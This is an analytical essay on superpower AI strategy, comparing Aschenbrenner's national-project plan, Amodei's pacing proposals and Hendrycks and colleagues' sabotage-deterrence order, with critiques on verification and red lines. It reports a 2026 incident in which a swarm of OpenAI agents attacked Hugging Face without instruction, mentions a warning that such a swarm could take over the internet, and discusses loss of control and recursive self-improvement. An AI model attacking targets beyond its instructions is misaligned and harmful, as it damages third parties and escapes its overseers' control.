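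*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that circulated on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that claim of inevitability. Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim describes what will happen, but the essay argues that his narrative is "performative", meaning that it makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who studied how states dealt with threats to all of humanity in the twentieth century. Sears found that states failed to eliminate those threats because governments treated them as matters of national defence, to be met with force and deterrence, rather than as dangers to everyone.

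Some evidence on the American side supports this. The Commission asked for a Manhattan Project for AGI five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, though the timing doesn't prove that he influenced it. The evidence on the Chinese side is weaker, because Beijing still wasn't pursuing AGI as a national goal in April 2026, according to Chan's testimony. Aschenbrenner could also reply that governments would react to what AI can do, whatever anyone wrote.

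A different objection is that Aschenbrenner's forecast is wrong. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that modern armies depend completely on electricity, yet no government ran a secret crash program to develop it. The same was true of steel and computing, where the state was one customer among many. Nationalisation is expensive, and governments have usually kept their military edge without it. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence is more like a nuclear weapon than like electricity, and that the project he envisions relies on contracts and a joint venture.

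The events of 2026 partly test Aschenbrenner's forecast. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The attack was close to the autonomous hacking that Aschenbrenner expected to alarm Washington. The government responded with a voluntary accord and a new task force, and the laboratories remained separate. One alarming incident was not enough to bring on the project he described, but the dates he gave have not yet passed, so it is too early to call the forecast a failure.

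*Current Affairs*, a left-wing American magazine, objected to the politics of the entente. It called Amodei's worldview, with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other, "shockingly simplistic", and argued that the military he would strengthen was itself in dangerous hands. The criticism is polemical, but Amodei shares part of the worry. In June 2026 he wrote that he didn't think AI could safely be entrusted entirely to either governments or companies, and he wanted to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. He has said less about what allies should do if the coalition's strongest member ignores such limits.

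### How much time would a lead buy?

In both plans, the lead provides time for safety work. Aschenbrenner suggests that the United States might have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or devote much of its computing power to making AI controllable. It could do that and stay ahead with a two-year lead but not with a two-month lead, in which case he expects that it would race with no caution at all.

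The United States can't use its whole lead for safety work, however, because it must stay far enough ahead to give China a reason to accept its offer. Aschenbrenner thinks mere months could be enough. If the United States must stay three months ahead, for example, a two-year lead leaves 21 months for safety.

The real lead is much shorter than two years. In late November 2026, Amodei estimated that US companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Subtracting the same three-month margin leaves three to nine months. The six-month pause that Aschenbrenner had in mind would use up half of a twelve-month lead and all of a six-month one.

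These numbers help explain how Amodei's position changed. In January 2026 he still wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, which summarised his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argued that the main task was to avoid squandering the lead in computing power. By September he wanted the industry to slow down because of the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build better AI, which he thought had sped up progress drastically since the summer.

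*We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. They would need government help because some of that coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that the other side was complying.

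Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. Democracies with a lead of six to twelve months can't gain that much time by slowing down on their own, unless they are willing to fall behind. They would need a longer lead, or China would have to slow down too, and Amodei pursued both. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reported that he backed tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, described the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the new US–China hotline.

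This is a change from 2024, when Amodei's plan was to offer China terms after it had become isolated. He now wants to talk to China while the race is still close. But he hasn't given up the earlier plan, and he still thinks that democracies must lead and that a complete halt would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has shown how difficult it is for one company to use a country's lead to slow down. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to twelve months. But Freedom Bunker noted that Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October, so the delay mostly set back Anthropic, and the United States may not have slowed down at all. Aschenbrenner's merged project would avoid this problem, which is probably the best argument for it. Amodei wants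 Congress to solve it by making every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one.

President Trump opposed slowing down. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins".

Other proposals also combine a longer lead with early talks. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, supports extending the US lead to gain more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. It also calls for faster work on verification, so that governments that distrust each other could make agreements, and for using the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to check compliance. IFP reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the government to build the capacity to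 pace automated AI research through international coordination. Verification tools would be useful whoever was ahead, so governments could start developing them before settling whether China would accept terms from a position of weakness.

### Would China accept terms from weakness?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both assume that China would recognize that it had lost and accept the deal. But China would first have to believe this, and the strongest evidence of an American lead would be secret systems inside American data centers. A bluffing US government would make the same claims as a truthful one. Washington could prove its lead by demonstrating what its AI could do, but that would also show China what to copy or attack.

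Even if China were behind, it might have good reasons to think it could still catch up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why people treat the quality of AI models as decisive when manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and minerals also matter. Aschenbrenner himself made a detailed case in 2024 that China could compete. In a decade, it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States had in total. Its domestically made AI chips gave perhaps a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's, but chips are only part of the cost of a data center, and much of the price of Nvidia's chips is profit.

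The Chinese reaction to *We Must Pace the Frontier* was hostile, even though Amodei was asking American companies to slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". This was a newspaper's opinion rather than Beijing's negotiating position, and Beijing agreed to an incident channel and a dialogue with Washington that same month, so it was willing to talk while it was behind. But those talks treated the two countries as equals and required China to give up almost nothing, so they are weak evidence of whether it would renounce superintelligence.

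Some of the hostility may come from how Amodei makes his case. Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, complains in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to Singapore's *Straits Times*, that Amodei calls China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expects it to negotiate. Falcucci cites a study which found that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though he concedes that the study was about the public, not leaders. He would rather start from what both countries stand to lose, as the superpowers did in the Cold War arms talks that Amodei mentions.

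The nuclear precedent gives limited support to the idea that rivals would accept terms from a position of weakness. Aschenbrenner is right that many countries gave up the bomb in return for peaceful technology and a degree of safety. But the main rivals of the United States accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty after they had the weapon. The Soviet Union helped write it when it already had a large arsenal, and China joined only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power.

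Besides accepting the deal or continuing to compete, China could attack the leader's data centers. Situational Awareness warns that every rival would have a strong incentive to disable them during a limited window before the leader pulled irreversibly ahead. Aschenbrenner's offer has to come within that window, after China has lost hope of winning but before any attack.

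## Why would rivals sabotage a national AGI program, and what order does that argument propose?

Aschenbrenner hopes the United States will make China an offer before China attacks American data centers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to threaten an attack much earlier, while the race is still undecided. They conclude that the United States shouldn't start a Manhattan Project for AI.

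The paper came out in March 2025, when the idea of a national AGI program was gaining ground in Washington. As Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had just said that the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project". Nolan describes the paper's alternative as international cooperation and widely shared research, but the paper mostly presents cooperation as something states would accept because they can hurt each other.

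### The argument for sabotage

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A state that builds superintelligence will either control it, and so be able to dominate its rivals, or lose control of it.
2. Its rivals' survival is in danger in both cases.
3. Rivals can see a large AI project coming, and they have the means to damage it.
4. Therefore rivals will threaten to sabotage the project, and will do it if the threat fails.

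The first premise relies on an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as fully autonomous AI research and development, whereas today AI assists human researchers. In a podcast interview published as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 researchers that might suddenly have 100,000 world-class artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed. On paper that equals ten million researchers, although they would all have to share the same computing power for their experiments. A country that had been a few months ahead could then leave everyone behind. It could also lose control, because people would have little time to check what the AI systems were designing.

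A third possible outcome is that the project fails or produces something useful but not overwhelming, in which case rivals would have had nothing to fear. But they can't wait to find out, because by the time they knew the project had succeeded, they might be unable to stop it.

The second premise is awkward for people who work on AI safety, because a breakthrough in controlling AI would not reassure China. It would remove the danger of a runaway system but leave the danger of American domination. American promises wouldn't help much either, because of the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect Russia to be reassured by a US pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Everyone shares the danger of losing control, however, and Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies would have good reason to be alarmed.

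In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt ask American readers to imagine that China is ahead and about to reach superintelligence. They argue that the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, whether or not China could control the system, and that readers who agree should expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to reason the same way about an American project.

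This is a good test of whether a reader believes that the leader would be trusted. It is weaker as a prediction, because governments consider many attacks that they never carry out. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries built nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that a government would be more willing to sabotage a data center with software than to bomb a country, because it is a much smaller step.

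The third premise is that rivals could easily detect a crash program and learn much more about it from spies inside. Satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data center in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. Hendrycks calls the American AI industry "basically an open book" to China, since its companies have weak security and many of their best researchers are Chinese nationals whose families Beijing could pressure.

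A frontier AI project is also easy to damage, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A government could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it wanted to spend on getting ahead.

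Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion covers only what rivals would do. It doesn't follow that the leader would stop. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, makes this step explicit by restating the argument as three claims about the United States and China:

- China would expect a US monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. Delaney gives this a probability of about 70%.
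- If so, China would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months. He gives this about 60%.
- If so, the United States would back down and not risk a world war. He gives this about 60% too.

These figures multiply to about 25%. They are one researcher's judgement, but they show how a conclusion that depends on several fairly likely steps can itself be unlikely. Delaney also separates the forecast that sabotage will restrain the race from the recommendation that states should help it do so. Hendrycks and colleagues defend both the forecast and the recommendation, but someone could accept the forecast and still dislike the result, for instance because the threats might lead to nuclear war.

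### The case against a Manhattan Project

Hendrycks and colleagues think comparisons with the wartime Manhattan Project leave out how other countries would react. A Manhattan Project for AI, they write, "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (the death of everyone). The original project had to stay secret only until it produced a weapon, and it largely did. A modern project's budget and buildings would reveal its purpose years before it had any means of defending itself.

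Hendrycks also thinks that the American lead is too small. He told Frazier that the plan had been for the United States to extend its lead, build superintelligence and then tell other countries what to do. But he thought American and Chinese models were roughly level by March 2025, so the United States could no longer count on a large lead. A small lead also gives a rival more reason to sabotage the program, because the rival has a real chance of winning if it can slow the leader down and so has more to lose by waiting.

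Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even a fairly successful American project could end badly. In one outcome they diagram, the United States stays in control of its AI but never gets a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, but China has seen the United States try to gain a monopoly and treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

The argument that rivals would sabotage a national program applies most strongly to Aschenbrenner's plan, which openly aims for a decisive lead. The Commission asked only for AGI and American "leadership", but China could hardly be sure that such a well-funded, high-priority program would stop at AGI.

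The benefit of leaving the work to companies is less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues write that several "AI Manhattan Projects" aiming for superintelligence are already under way, funded by some of the world's most powerful corporations. China would have as much to fear from a superintelligence that a company built and the US government then took over as from one built by a national project. Hendrycks doesn't expect companies to stop voluntarily, because competition leaves them little choice. Refusing to start a national project removes a very visible provocation, but the reason for sabotage remains if private laboratories keep going.

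### From espionage to strikes

The mildest response open to rivals is espionage, which reveals what a project is doing without damaging it. Rivals could then move to covert sabotage that makes a training run fail or produce a worse model, and then to open cyberattacks. Physical strikes on data centers are much more dangerous, and the final step is attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks thinks strikes would be "pretty needless", since an attacker could do enough damage by other means. Delaney considers each step much less likely than the one before it.

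Hendrycks and Khoja stress that these attacks are preventive. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, so the victim has to know who attacked, but a saboteur who wrecks a training run succeeds even if nobody finds out who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. That precedent is encouraging for a saboteur, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States and China both do.

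A small calculation shows how much retaliation matters. It is an illustration that does not appear in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a rival would suffer a loss L if the leader's project ended in disaster, meaning either domination or loss of control. Sabotage would cut the chance of that disaster by d. It would cost c to carry out, and with probability q the leader would respond with retaliation that cost the rival R. The rival gains from sabotage if

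**d × L > c + q × R**

Suppose L is 100 and sabotage cuts the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points, so d is 0.2 and the gain is 20. Suppose also that the rival loses 2 by carrying out the operation and faces a 30% chance of retaliation, which would make it lose another 40. Its expected loss from sabotage is 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 14. This is less than the gain of 20, so the rival should go ahead, and a leader who knows this has a reason not to start the project.

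Now suppose that retaliation would inflict a loss of 80. The rival's expected loss from sabotage rises to 2 + 0.3 × 80 = 26, which is more than the gain of 20. The rival would not carry out the sabotage, so its threat fails to deter the project. The expected loss equals the gain when retaliation inflicts a loss of 60. The leader can therefore protect its project by threatening a harsh enough response, which is what Delaney suggests to those who would rather see the United States race.

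The rival could use a method that was harder to trace. The chance of retaliation might then fall to 10%, and the expected loss would drop to 10 even with R at 80. Sabotage would be worthwhile again, as long as it still did as much damage. But a subtle operation might cut the chance of disaster by only 5 points, for a gain of 5, which wouldn't justify an expected loss of 10. The argument by Hendrycks and colleagues depends on attacks that are mild enough to avoid a war and effective enough to stop a project, and it isn't obvious that many attacks are both.

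The two governments would also be relying on different estimates. If Washington believed its threats had deterred China, while Beijing thought Washington was bluffing, the United States would go ahead with its program and China would attack, each acting sensibly on its own beliefs.

### Red lines and a ladder of responses

Much of the order that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is meant to prevent that kind of mistake. They think the threat of sabotage already exists, but that states should make it safer and more predictable. Governments would tell each other which activities they consider intolerable and agree on an escalation ladder, a known sequence of responses from mild to severe. An early, limited attack would then be a warning, and the leading state could stop before anything worse happened.

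Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line is an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation by itself. They think sabotage would be justified if this were happening in a rival state. They reject AGI as a red line because the term is too vague for a rival to know what to avoid. Under their rule, the Commission's program could in principle reach AGI without crossing the line, as long as people still did a real share of the research.

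Hendrycks prefers to talk about particular capabilities. An AI with expert knowledge of viruses would be dangerous in terrorists' hands, but he doubts it would give one superpower a reason to sabotage another. An AI that could find nuclear submarines might, because it would threaten the other side's ability to strike back. However, Hendrycks and Khoja don't want every red line to be exact. They think some ambiguity also deters, and that governments could clarify what they mean by talking regularly. Critics doubt this would work when AI improves so gradually.

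### Keeping an attack small

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build big data centers far from cities. An attack on a data center might well disable the power plant beside it, and if that plant also supplied a city, hospitals and homes could lose power. In the calculation above, a remote site makes R smaller, since the victim has less to avenge. States would also develop better cyberattacks so they wouldn't have to use missiles.

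Under this proposal, states should also leave their projects somewhat exposed to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a government that hardened its AI program against sabotage could look as if it were preparing a bid for dominance. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited their missile defences and left each open to the other's attack.

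This is almost the reverse of Aschenbrenner's advice, which was to shut Chinese spies out. Hendrycks told Frazier that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years, hurt American competitiveness and make the situation less stable. But he and his co-authors also want companies to keep model weights away from rogue actors. Security would therefore have to stop a terrorist group but let in a foreign intelligence service, which is difficult to achieve. If China stole the weights, they could also leak from there.

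### Inspection

Spying is a poor way to decide whether to attack, because a rival might sabotage a data center that only runs chatbots or miss the one developing AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to use the threat of sabotage as leverage for inspections. Their precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which members let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over and photograph their territory.

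An inspector who read a company's code could steal it, so the paper suggests that AI systems might inspect the project on site and report only whether it was keeping the rules. The paper calls this speculative. It also raises the idea of joint off-switches, which would let more than one state shut a project down.

The calculation shows why a leader might admit inspectors. If they satisfied the rival that the chance of disaster was only 5%, sabotage could reduce it by no more than that, so the rival would gain at most 5 from an attack with an expected loss of 14. If the leader refused to admit anyone, the rival would have to assume the worst. Giving up some secrecy would therefore make the leader's data centers safer.

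*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brings up Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Yudkowsky's plan starts with an agreement and uses force to uphold it, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues start with the threat of force and hope that it will lead to agreements. Their approach can begin without a treaty, but each state then judges for itself when to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable versions of their regime would need verification and enforcement.

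### Chips, model weights and continued competition

The superpowers would threaten each other over superintelligence and work together to keep dangerous AI from everyone else. Governments would track advanced chips by reporting suspicious shipments and checking that old chips were no longer in use. Chips could contain features that confirm their location. Hendrycks thinks the United States and China could cooperate here because neither would gain from a terrorist group that could design a virus or bring down a power grid. This is probably the easiest part of the order to negotiate, since it requires very little of either country.

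Hendrycks expects countries to keep racing to build better robots, drones and AI chips, and thinks this competition would be stable as long as nobody tried to get superintelligence first. He and his co-authors want the United States to make more of its own chips, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would wipe out the United States' main advantage. In March 2025, he put the chance of an invasion this decade at over 20%, based on the views of many forecasters.

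The permitted race would be hard to separate from the forbidden one, because the chips that run factories and drones can also run a recursion. In their TIME article, Hendrycks and Schmidt called for stronger export controls on AI chips and described their deterrence framework as a way "to maintain strategic advantage". China might reasonably wonder whether the framework was meant to maintain a balance between equals or to keep China in second place.

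### A joint project, much later

Hendrycks and colleagues leave open the possibility of developing superintelligence later. In their conclusion, they imagine that once AI has made countries richer and relations between them have improved, states could begin a slow, "multilaterally supervised" recursion, accept very little risk, and negotiate how to share the benefits. Hendrycks told Frazier that states might tolerate such a project if it had clear benefit-sharing or was "something more multilateral", but that this would come "much later on".

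The TIME article doesn't mention a joint project, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe only the stage before one. They hope deterrence will hold off superintelligence "for some years", until states can move to a system based on verification. Delaney agrees that the arrangement's survival would depend on verification, since without it each side would be tempted to break out secretly before the other did.

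"Superintelligence Strategy" says even less about a permanent institution. It favors the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons over the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for an international authority that would control atomic energy itself. Under the model it favors, inspectors check what states do with their own facilities but don't run them. The paper doesn't draft a charter for an AI agency, however, and Hendrycks expects most of the reduction in risk to come from how the United States, China and Russia deal with one another, not necessarily through the United Nations.

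### The five questions

Countries gain a place in this order through their ability to do damage, not through shared values. China has a place because it could sabotage an American project, and so does Russia, although it has little chance of building superintelligence first. In one respect, the order is much wider than Amodei's coalition, because it includes the main rival from the start. But a country that could neither build nor sabotage an advanced project would have no leverage, even though a loss of control would endanger it just as much.

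The start of a recursion would trigger sabotage, and that is a fairly specific event, though outsiders would struggle to see it. A joint project would have to wait for prosperity and better relations, but the paper names no date, capability or test that would show when the time had come.

Intelligence agencies would handle verification at first, and inspectors, perhaps including AI inspectors, would take over some of the work later. China would get more than Aschenbrenner or Amodei offered it in 2024, because both sides would examine each other's projects before either had won.

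The leader would give up some secrecy, some protection against attack and the freedom to start a recursion alone. It would keep its companies, its chips and any lead it had in ordinary AI. No other state would control any part of its systems, so this would not yet be a handover. But the leader would accept these limits while it was still ahead, whereas in Aschenbrenner's plan it accepts limits only after it has won.

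Afterwards, every state that could carry out sabotage would have a kind of veto for as long as the threat worked. This partly solves the commitment problem, since a leading state that broke its word could lose its data centers. The supervised project would be harder to police, because the country hosting its machines could expel the other members' staff just as superintelligence came within reach. The others could still attack then, but they would lose their veto if they waited until the host had a system that could protect itself.

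## Would the threat of sabotage hold, and would it lead to agreement?

A veto by sabotage works only if the saboteur can detect a dangerous project, seriously damage it and withstand the response. Critics doubted all three. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation in the same month as *Superintelligence Strategy*, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja replied to this paper and several other critics that September. Their general answer is that these critics blame deterrence for dangers that come from the race itself. If poor intelligence or a sudden breakthrough would push a frightened government into attacking early, they argue, it would do so even without a written doctrine.

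That is a good defence of the forecast that states will threaten sabotage, but a weaker defence of the advice, because governments that followed the advice would have better cyberweapons and more exposed data centers than they otherwise would.

### Can a rival see the danger coming?

Satellites can find a huge data center, but they can't show what its chips are computing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in the magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that data centers, chips and computing power are an unreliable guide to progress because a better algorithm can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop than its American competitors. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them.

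American spies might therefore wrongly conclude that chips stockpiled for a nationwide cloud service were part of a bid for superintelligence, or miss a new model design altogether.

False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 100 large data centers and one of them is running an intelligence recursion. A rival's spies have a 90% chance of identifying that one, but they also wrongly flag 5% of the others. On average, they flag 0.9 sites correctly and 4.95 wrongly, so only about 15% of their alarms are correct. If a second, independent source were equally accurate, about 77% of the alarms that both sources raised would be correct. Inspectors could provide that second source, which is a strong argument for using them alongside spies.

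Hendrycks and Khoja think spies can already see a lot, since security at most AI companies is lax. *America's Superintelligence Project*, the April 2025 report by the Harris brothers of Gladstone AI, supports this view for American companies. After a year of research and interviews with over 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and researchers at top AI labs, the brothers conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab in the United States. At times China may know more than the US government about OpenAI's latest advances, because American agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies. This judgement relies heavily on unnamed sources, but some public cases support it, such as that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms.

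The United States probably knows less about China's AI projects than China knows about American ones. Many Chinese companies publish their models, but AI Frontiers expects their labs to be much harder to infiltrate than American labs. If so, Washington would be more likely than Beijing to attack by mistake or to miss real recursive self-improvement.

China could also use its good view of American labs to win the race through sabotage, rather than to deter the United States. National security professionals told the Harrises it was a "very real possibility" that China would watch an American lab come close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, covertly sabotage the lab and let Chinese companies finish the work.

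### Does sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI critique but speaks only for himself, uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its plan will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the consequences would outweigh the benefits even if the plan succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on denial, which strategists often consider more stable. But denial deters a determined state only if sabotage would almost guarantee that its project fails.

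Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do that. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice any tampering, return to the last good copy and carry on. Destroying the hardware would be difficult too, because AI chips come in several kinds and sit in many buildings under different operators. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected.

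In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis knows, the United States and China often sabotage each other covertly, and both keep developing AI at a slower pace. He has not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development in a game. He admits that the sample is small, and the outcome of a game also depends on what its designers assume about the damage. If he is right, though, a state that wanted a stronger threat would have to aim it at targets unrelated to AI, which would be deterrence by punishment and much closer to war.

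Rehman and colleagues argue that even a believable threat might fail. A state would lose its project whether it halted to avoid an attack or pressed on and was attacked, so it may as well press on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals would tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all a recursion, so a state could keep its data centers and develop AI in a safer way. This works if the safer way is nearly as good, but a government convinced that only a recursion could win the race would still feel it was being asked to give up everything.

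Delay also matters more than the critics suggest when the race is close. The six-month delay in Delaney's forecast would erase at least half of an American lead of six to twelve months. But if the United States then delayed China by six months, the gap would return to its original size, and both countries would reach superintelligence six months later. Mutual sabotage would be a crude joint slowdown, without the inspections or trust that could make a negotiated one last.

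### Where is the red line when progress is gradual?

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Delaney, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that AI development has no moment as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A country could approach superintelligence in steps so small that no single one would justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

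AI companies were already partway to automating AI research when *Superintelligence Strategy* came out. Insiders told the Harris brothers that AI had written as much as half of the code at their labs in February 2025, and they expected 75% by the end of the year. No particular percentage marks the start of a recursion. A company could also stay just short of "fully autonomous" research by having a few people approve work they barely understood.

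Abecassis also thinks that a red line at recursive self-improvement would come dangerously late. Training a model to be better at programming will probably make it better at AI research too, even if its developers don't intend it, and they can't reliably predict by how much. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training by giving it better tools. A foreign government might not have time to notice and respond before permitted software work leads to a decisive weapon.

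Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to disrupt it. They also argue that an inexact line can still deter. Their example is American generals, who have indicated that they would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive. Nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing. A grid failure is obvious, so the only doubt is whether the damage is bad enough for retaliation, but a rival watching an AI company might not know whether anything had happened.

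Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor far more easily. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also mean restricting a vast industry. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites projections that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will pass a trillion dollars by 2027. A government would find it easier to negotiate limits on all that investment than to threaten it by surprise. Abecassis later worked with Scher and other colleagues to draft such limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes that states agree to halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications.

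### Would a strike lead to war?

A state can deter sabotage the way it deters other attacks. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which declared that the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same warning to show that ambiguity can deter. But if the warning deters China from attacking the power grid, it could also deter China from attacking data centers, and then China couldn't credibly threaten the sabotage that is supposed to restrain the United States.

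Physical attacks look even less usable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats the RAND argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that the United States apparently couldn't tell whether a long-range missile from China carried a nuclear warhead, so it might respond as if every one did.

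Hendrycks and Khoja expect sabotage to start small, which would give both sides time to talk. AI Frontiers warns that fear could prompt an attack before talks succeed, because if each government thinks the other is about to attack, each has a reason to attack first. Rendall and colleagues describe a related danger. If covert cyberattacks had compromised one side's systems without its knowledge, both governments could enter a war believing they had a good chance of winning.

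The attacker might not be a government. If a Chinese company's AI agents attacked an American data center on their own, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the US government might well not believe it was an accident. Sabotage can work even if nobody identifies the saboteur, but the victim would still have to decide whom to blame and could start a war by guessing wrong.

### Would the threat drive projects into hiding?

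A government that feared sabotage could put its data centers underground, spread them out or surround them with defenses. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the cost of these measures, and the suspicion they would arouse, to discourage governments from taking them.

The evidence on cost supports them. The Harris brothers found that American data centers depend on key components made in China, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years. Edouard Harris warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because nobody could retrofit them to the necessary standard. Brookings doubts that even reinforced or underground buildings would reliably survive a long campaign by cheap drones.

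At least one state has already attacked data centers. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East in response to the American military operation against Iran. Brookings reports structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. According to Iranian state media, the Revolutionary Guards chose the site in Bahrain because it supported US military and intelligence work.

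Wildeford and Delaney described missile attacks on data centers as something the world considered "beyond the pale". That is harder to say after Iran's drone attack on data centers in March 2026. But Iran was retaliating in a war, against sites outside the United States, and its stated aim was not to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The attack shows how easily drones can damage a data center, but it is little evidence of whether China would hit one on American soil in peacetime.

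Data centers will probably stay vulnerable for some years, but many advisers want to change that as fast as possible. The Harrises want a new site with security built in from the start. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* urges Western nations to protect their data centers against theft and sabotage, although two of its researchers wrote about the deterrence that vulnerability might bring. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the Cold War to argue that a more resilient AI industry would make conflict less likely. A president who deliberately left the country's most valuable computers exposed to China would have to reject this advice and defend the decision to voters.

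A national program would sharpen the conflict. The Harrises say theirs should be part of an offensive effort that "disrupts similar projects by adversaries", and that the government should use new AI capabilities to buy the United States more time. Their project would therefore both resist sabotage and carry it out, which would be a very clear sign of a bid for dominance by Hendrycks and Khoja's standard.

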